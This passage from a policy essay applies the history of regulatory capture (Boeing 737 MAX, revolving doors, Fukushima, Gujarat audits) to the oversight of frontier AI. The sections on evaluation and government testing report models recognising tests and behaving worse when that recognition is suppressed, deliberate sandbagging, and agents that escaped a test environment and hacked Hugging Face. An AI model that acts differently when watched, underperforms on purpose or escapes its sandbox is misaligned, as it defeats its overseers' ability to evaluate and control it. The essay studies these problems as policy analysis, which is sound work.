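A legislature doesn't need this level of proof to take precautions. It can bar an examiner from holding shares in a developer because the incentive is obvious, just as a bank can require two signatures without suspecting its staff. Punishing or abolishing an agency requires stronger evidence. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better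 served by abolishing or replacing the regulation. To justify abolition, a critic would have to show both that capture had occurred and that it had left the public no better off than it would be without a regulator.

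## Dependence on the industry's own information

In Laffont and Tirole's model the agency investigates for itself, so the firm has to reward it for keeping quiet about what it finds. Many real agencies can't investigate without the firm's records, engineers and equipment. A firm that supplies the evidence decides what the agency finds out, so it doesn't need to offer anybody a favour. The regulators can be honest, and even hostile to the industry, and still reach the conclusion the firm prefers.

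### How firms shape what a regulator knows

The simplest method is selective disclosure, in which a firm reports some of its findings, all of which can be true, and withholds the rest. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why this should often fail. If a buyer knows that a seller has a test result and the seller won't show it, the buyer assumes the result is bad, so every seller except the one with the worst result does better by disclosing. A sceptical regulator can reason the same way, but only if it knows that the firm has a result to disclose.

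A firm can also bury a fact by giving the regulator too much information. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies have to consider what interested parties submit about a proposed rule, and nothing limits how much anyone may submit. Parties may be unable to raise an objection in court later if they leave it out, so their lawyers include everything. Wagner blames Congress and the courts for never requiring anyone to filter the information. Some of the legal doctrines that encourage these huge submissions were meant to open decisions to public view, but only well-informed insiders can follow the resulting record.

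Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters measured the imbalance in 2011, using federal standards for toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published a proposal, industry contacted it informally about 170 times as often as public-interest groups did. That figure doesn't measure influence, but hearing about technical problems almost entirely from one side is a likely route to cultural capture, which Engstrom notes is also called "cognitive" capture.

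A third method is for the firm to design the test. Whoever designs it decides which failures to look for, how long to look and what counts as a pass. A regulator with no test of its own can confirm that the firm followed the procedure and still learn nothing about a danger the procedure leaves out.

### Delegated certification at Boeing

Delegated certification, in which a firm's own employees certify compliance on the regulator's behalf, lets the firm use all of these methods. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries use it too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The fullest account of how it worked for the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation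 in which they received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf. They might be company employees or independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a programme that gave this authority to companies instead. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 authorised representatives of its own. They communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

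The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. According to an international panel of aviation authorities, the tasks that the FAA first kept and then delegated included safety documents on the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes.

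Boeing paid the representatives' salaries and supervised their work. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but Boeing ran the survey itself. The committee obtained it from a whistleblower. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told investigators that they knew about the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

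### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

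Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to. Unless someone told the FAA about the simulator session,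 it would not have known to ask.

In June 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that the staff had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the lawyers had left out the part of the record about what to tell outsiders.

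In March 2016 two Boeing executives approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. That June, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, but colleagues downplayed them and nobody reported them to the FAA.

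On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

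### Shortage or influence

The committee's staff attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture. A rival explanation is that the agency was overstretched and the aircraft was complicated. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, about one for every 62 Boeing representatives, and only six of them were senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already reported in 2015 that the FAA had no adequate way to work out how many overseers it needed, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors instead of threats to critical systems.

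The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) also gives this explanation some support. Auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing model. They also concluded that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) added that the FAA still struggled with limited engineering resources.

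If the FAA had employed twice as many engineers, it would have had a better chance of catching the problem with MCAS. The international panel thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have noticed that the system could overpower other flight controls. But the FAA still would not have had Boeing's simulator result.

More engineers would not have helped where the FAA's specialists had already found a problem. The specialists objected to a rudder-cable design on the MAX and to the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. The committee found that managers overruled them to support Boeing's business interests. These decisions are the best evidence of capture in the case, but neither caused the crashes. Further evidence comes from a survey of FAA safety staff. In the certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety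 decisions, though only a quarter of the staff surveyed took part.

The shortage might itself have resulted from industry influence. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on reforming certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing delegation specialist co-chaired the resulting committee, and the FAA used its recommendations in plans to expand delegation. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers warned that a reorganisation would reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs.

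But Congress had openly asked for delegation, and American airlines had only one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, so officials could sincerely have believed that it was working. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the overruling of specialists is fairly strong evidence of capture, while the staffing is weak evidence. Too few engineers and too little disclosure explain the failure to catch the flaws in MCAS better than influence over FAA officials does.

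### What changed, and what Boeing got back

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each person Boeing selects as a representative and assign its own staff to advise them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. A company faces penalties if its supervisors interfere with a representative's work. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), Chairman Peter DeFazio urged the FAA to implement the act without delay.

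In February 2021 the inspector general still doubted that the FAA, as structured, could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, and made 14 recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. Three years later a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault, which better scrutiny of the design would not have prevented.

Boeing has since regained some authority to approve newly built aircraft. Each one needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, in alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the factory. Earlier that year, it had renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. Checking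 individual aircraft would not have caught the flaws in MCAS, because the software was part of the approved design.

### Who controls the evidence about frontier AI

Most outside evaluators of AI depend on the developer even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. The FAA could legally refuse a certificate. American AI evaluators still need the developer's consent, so they can examine only what the developer chooses to show them, as specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations warn.

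Access also varies in depth. An examiner might only be able to send the model questions, or might also see its written reasoning, test a version without safeguards, or inspect and retrain the model. Deeper access can come with conditions. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had let it read the model's full reasoning and had answered questions about how it trained the model. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. Readers can't check whether that review changed any findings.

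Evaluators also have little time. In April 2025 METR said it had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, o3, in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that it expected more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week before a release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. The FAA had several years to examine the MAX, much longer than even the longest review the American AI Security Act would allow the NSA.

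Testing also takes a lot of computing power. To be 95% confident that a dangerous behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, an examiner needs about 3,000 runs in which it never occurs, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If each run is a long task that costs $20, testing one version of one model for one behaviour costs $60,000.

The developer often pays for those runs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the law scholar Kevin Frazier told a panel the two organisations had worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.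 At the invented price of $20 a run, those credits would buy fewer than seven tests of the kind just described. Frazier did not work on the report, so his account is second-hand. He said the missing files left basic questions open, including how far the hack had reached into OpenAI's own systems.

Developers also pay for some of the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. It had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of its role only in December 2024. Epoch withheld some problems so that it could check results independently. This arrangement is tolerable for a mathematics test but would be harder to accept for a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

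Dickinson's second reason for preferring courts to new AI rules is that legislatures and agencies can't gather the detailed, changing information they would need. Courts can at least compel companies to produce documents, but they usually do so after the harm has occurred. The evidence about the Boeing 737 MAX also came out after the harm. A judge also knows less about frontier models than a specialist examiner does. Dickinson's argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against giving an examiner the right to demand records before a release.

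### Models that recognise tests

In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test for years without discovering this. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

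An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. The experiment shows that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

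Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, remarked in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor that it might be in a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and in some settings the model behaved somewhat worse. So its good behaviour in tests seems to have depended partly on recognising that they were tests. Only someone with access to the model's internals, usually the developer, can run that experiment.

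Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before the model's release in February 2026. According to Anthropic's published account, Apollo saw no significant evidence of egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model said so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment. To find out how such a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, an examiner would want records of real use, the AI equivalent of measuring cars on the road, but the developer holds those records too.

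### Testing capacity in government

Supporters of public oversight can reply that governments are already building the expertise they lack. The UK AI Security Institute is the best example. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Its staff found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested, but they also found that safeguards were improving. One kind of attack took them ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Both findings came from the institute's own tests, so it was not merely repeating developers' claims.

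The institute also develops Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which companies and other governments use. This partly reverses government's usual dependence on industry, and it is evidence against the claim that officials can't keep up with the technology.

The institute does less to solve the problem of access. In a study published in December 2025, one of its teams secretly trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. Questioning the models failed because a model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. In later experiments, retraining an underperforming model on a single correct example consistently restored its full performance, but the method sometimes improved honest models too, which caused false alarms. Even a skilled examiner can't use this method if they can only send questions to a developer's servers.

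## Staff who move between regulator and industry

The UK AI Security Institute got some of its expertise by hiring people who had worked for the developers it tests. Developers can hire them back, usually for much more money. This two-way movement of staff is called the revolving door, and people often treat it as proof of capture. Economists have studied whether officials who later join the industry regulate it more leniently before they leave, and the results vary by agency.

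### Two opposed predictions

Suppose an inspector earns $100,000 and the firms she inspects pay $160,000 for similar work. She might go easy on a firm, hoping it will hire her. Or she might be unusually strict, because a record of difficult cases shows that she is good at her job.

Whether a tough or a lenient record pays better for a regulator's staff depends on what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends clients against the regulator may want someone who knows how it builds a case, and a tough record is good evidence of that knowledge. The same record is a handicap if the firm mainly wants someone friendly in the agency.

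De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may also find jobs more useful than bribes, because everyone can see the jobs while bribes have to be kept secret. Officials who see a lenient colleague move to a well-paid post learn that the firm rewards leniency.

Strictness can harm the public too. Officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules benefit when the rules are so complicated that only insiders understand them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) calls this the "regulatory schooling" view.

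### Favours to future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 63% of the applications overall. They were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application from a firm that later hired them, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%.

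The comparison holds up well against the obvious objections. Some of the estimates compare the same examiner's decisions across different firms, so examiners who are generous to everyone can't explain the result. The office also assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found three patterns that an examiner's sincere admiration for the firm she later joined does not explain very well. Examiners favoured firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the one that did. In the strictest comparison, they were 5 percentage points more likely to grant those firms' applications. They were also more lenient in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not.

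The extra patents seem to have been worse. Other patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had lowered the standard.

The effect is smaller among credit analysts, who work for private rating agencies and judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Some later take jobs at companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and tracked how the gap changed before the analysts moved. It found that they inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at a modest level, roughly 10% of a standard deviation.

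In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. She found some favouritism towards future employers, but the analysts who moved to investment banks were more accurate overall. So the prospect of a better job can improve most of an official's work and still corrupt the part that concerns her next employer.

### Strictness as a credential

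Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fit the second prediction better. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

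In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won more than their colleagues. The difference was clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm at the median for this specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. However, some outcomes were weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined a firm with many former SEC staff.

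All these cases had already reached court. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have recommended no charges, and the SEC doesn't publish data on people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the same objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before investigations reached litigation.

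The evidence on bank regulators points the same way but is less direct. Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if regulators won industry jobs by being lenient. But these figures cover whole agencies and states, so they could easily miss a bank that hired an examiner who had been lenient with it. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve to some extent".

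Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happened after financial firms hired former regulators as executives. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, 31% of the 994 listed firms in their sample had at least one director or senior executive from a regulator. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific swings in share price fell by about 7.5% of their average, and firms borrowed less. This suggests that firms hired former regulators to help manage risk, although a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might hire one as part of that plan. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire, but they could see only enforcement that the agencies had made public.

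### Why the results differ

A patent examiner decides largely alone, because the required approval from her supervisors is mostly a formality. The cover sheet of every letter shows her name and the law firm's, so the firm knows who did it a favour, but hardly anyone else examines her decisions. An SEC lawyer in court has to perform in front of a judge and opposing lawyers, some of whom may be future employers. Credit rating analysts are somewhere in between, since they have discretion but investors can compare their ratings with those of other agencies and eventually with actual defaults.

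This pattern suggests that an official tends to be lenient when she alone has wide discretion and few people can see how she uses it. But the pattern comes from comparing very different jobs, and one direct test doesn't support this explanation. deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers did not act differently in cases that attracted heavy media attention. The test may have had little chance of detecting a difference, because every case in the sample was already public.

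For a year after leaving, senior US federal officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer. The rule applies only to people whose base salary reached a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found unusually many salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. It estimates that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 each to preserve their job prospects.

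The SEC was exempt from this rule until around the end of 2013, and salaries there began to cluster below the threshold only after that. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now had fewer outside options, then became more active in enforcement. deHaan and colleagues, who studied the same agency, found instead that lawyers with outside prospects were tougher. But they measured how hard lawyers pressed cases already in court, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how much enforcement lawyers undertook. Both results could be right if lawyers show off in the cases they bring but are lenient about which ones to start.

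### Cultural capture

Cultural capture can lead officials to favour an industry even if they don't hope for a job there. The law professor James Kwak, whose main example was American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, argued that officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. An SEC official might have gone to the same law school as a bank's lawyers, admired their careers and met them at dinners. When a technical question has no clear answer, she will tend to trust their view.

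In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. One employee told him that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen capture set in. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that the SEC's leaders are a greater concern than its ordinary staff. It says division heads may bring the outlook of private practice with them, which a study of junior lawyers' later jobs would not detect.

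Cultural capture is hard to measure because it looks the same from outside as persuasion by a good argument. If an official decides after ten meetings with bankers that a rule is unnecessary, she may have absorbed their assumptions or learned something true. A link between industry experience and lenient decisions wouldn't show that the experience changed officials' minds, because people who already share the industry's outlook are more likely to work in it. deHaan and colleagues looked for such a link in a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. But this is weak evidence about assumptions that lawyers may share whether or not they have worked in private practice.

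### Japan's nuclear regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which it described as regulatory capture.

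The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between the agency and other parts of the ministry, so a strict inspector could expect to work later for people whose plans she had obstructed, even if she never took a job in industry.

Many did take such jobs. The Japanese call the practice *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In May 2011 the ministry disclosed that 68 of its former officials had gone to work for electricity companies over the previous 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, headed the ministry's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, and resigned in April, after the accident. That is little more than one official a year, and the figure doesn't link any job to a particular decision, so it is weaker evidence than the patent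 data.

The commission has stronger evidence about the regulators' work. It found that the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, had told power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification. According to the report, regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the plant's site could cause a total loss of power. The safety agency knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions but gave it no specific instructions to take any.

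Several causes of capture were present at once. The regulators depended on the companies' expertise, had career reasons to avoid trouble, and had told the public for years that the plants were safe. The commission thought these assurances made them reluctant to write new rules, since a new rule would imply that the old ones had been inadequate. This reluctance is the best-documented example of cultural capture in this case, although its effect can't be separated from that of the companies' lobbying against new rules.

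In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry and whose five commissioners need parliamentary approval. A "no-return rule" stops its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, but the law allowed exceptions for the first five years, and most of the initial staff came from the bodies it replaced. In 2022 officials who had started their careers in the economy ministry held the top three posts in its secretariat. The authority has nonetheless shown that it can refuse the industry. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because of a possible active fault beneath the reactor at Tsuruga.

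### Staffing at AI institutes and evaluators

People move between AI developers, government institutes and private evaluators. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. He had founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI.

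People have also moved from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Her institute had signed an agreement with the company in August 2024 for access to its models. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The UK's appointments watchdog allowed this on condition that he did not lobby the government for the company.

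None of these moves shows that anyone softened a finding. No published study links AI evaluators' findings to their later jobs, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. Such a study would be hard to do because the UK institute had tested only a little over 30 models in its first two years, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions to work with.

The pay gap in AI is much larger than at the patent office. After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a private firm might offer up to $160,000 to start. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. In the United States, the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic advertised research jobs that year with base salaries starting above $300,000. Shares widen the gap further. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that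 OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the top of the federal scale, though a few very large awards may raise that average.

Examiners who used to work for the company they examine may also still own shares in it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the agreements. While the terms were in force, an examiner who had come from OpenAI could have lost valuable shares by publishing a critical report.

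Many of these people also share funders and friends. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded much of the research on AI safety and gave the evaluator Apollo Research start-up money in 2023. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. When it granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined it in 2025.

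Kwak described ties like these, but it isn't obvious whether they make oversight stricter or weaker. Many people in this circle believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which might make them stricter examiners than outsiders. Critics who doubt that danger think this belief produces rules that protect established developers. An examiner could also be strict about the risks her friends worry about and careless about others, or trust a developer's safety team because she used to work with it.

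Studies of older regulators suggest that the effect of job prospects would vary with the task. Finding a way round a model's safeguards visibly demonstrates a skill that developers hire for, so an ambitious examiner has good reason to look hard. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable leaves more room for favours, because competent people can disagree about it and outsiders rarely see earlier drafts. This problem is worse because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas a patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to many others.

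### What a ban on later jobs would cost

Some of the best researchers would refuse to become examiners if they were barred from working for developers for some years after leaving. A two-year ban would cost someone with an average OpenAI share award about $3 million in shares, more than 15 years' pay at the top of the federal scale. Those who did join would return to a field that had changed a great deal in their absence. Excluding people who have already worked for developers would shrink the pool of candidates further and leave more room for politically motivated appointments.

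Regulators already struggle to keep their most qualified people. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of banking regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and that the better educated left sooner. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results don't justify a ban on moves to industry, because the chance of a private job may attract talented patent examiners and make them work harder.

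In the best available estimate, by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the federal restriction from one year to two would reduce the supply of staff by only 0.13%. It would also reduce leniency by only 0.5%, partly because officials can avoid the restriction by keeping their salaries below the threshold. But the federal rule only limits contact with the former agency, so people can still take the job and advise behind the scenes. A complete ban on joining an AI developer would be much more severe, and the pay gap between regulator and industry is far larger in AI.

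Narrower limits could have fewer drawbacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) favours restrictions that vary with the agency and the role. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, making permission to take a job depend on what the official reported is usually more efficient than banning all such jobs. Such a rule might let an examiner join a developer she had reported against but not one she had cleared, although examiners might then invent faults to remain eligible for jobs. An agency could also take an examiner off a case as soon as she starts negotiating with the developer. That would not prevent favours to companies she only hopes to approach. At the patent office, firms that never hired the examiner got at least half as much leniency as those that did.

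## Auditors and regulators paid by those they check

Under the client-pays model, the examined party chooses and pays its examiner. Companies buy audits of their accounts this way, borrowers buy credit ratings, and Illinois will soon require frontier developers to buy audits too. A firm that pays an examiner's employer can influence her while she is still writing the report, whereas one that wants to reward her with a job has to wait until she leaves.

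A client can influence auditors without asking for a favourable report. Suppose a factory owner receives a critical report and hires a different auditor the following year. Even if he gives no reason, other auditors in the district can see who lost the contract and guess why.

Leniency can also spread without anyone deciding to be lenient. Auditors differ in how they judge doubtful cases. If clients drop strict auditors slightly more often than lenient ones, the lenient ones will end up with most of the work, even if they all believe they report honestly.

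Auditors' need for a good reputation counteracts the pressure to please the companies that pay them. If investors think an auditor will sign anything, her signature is worthless to the company paying for it. But this only helps if the people who read the report care whether it is true and eventually find out. A firm that buys a report because the law requires one may want the cheapest one that complies.

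### An experiment on 473 factories

The Indian state of Gujarat had this kind of market for pollution audits. From 1996, its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured emissions on three visits and sent the results to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the board could decertify it for a false report.

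Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Measuring emissions properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The economists and the board ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four main changes:

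- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
- The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

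Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the readings taken on repeat visits exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Even some very clean plants received these barely passing results, presumably because inventing one was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the limit.

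The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which fits the way the board punished violations. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

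The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, but it began at the same time for every auditor in the new system. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

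The experiment has two further limits as a guide to auditing AI. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how auditors would behave if the industry paid into the pool. An AI audit may also be harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second engineer can repeat with the same instrument, because two competent examiners may disagree about whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. The finding about the old system probably applies better to AI. Gujarat's board could already decertify dishonest auditors, but this didn't deter them because hardly anyone checked their work. The FRONTIER Act relies on a similar power to revoke an examiner's licence.

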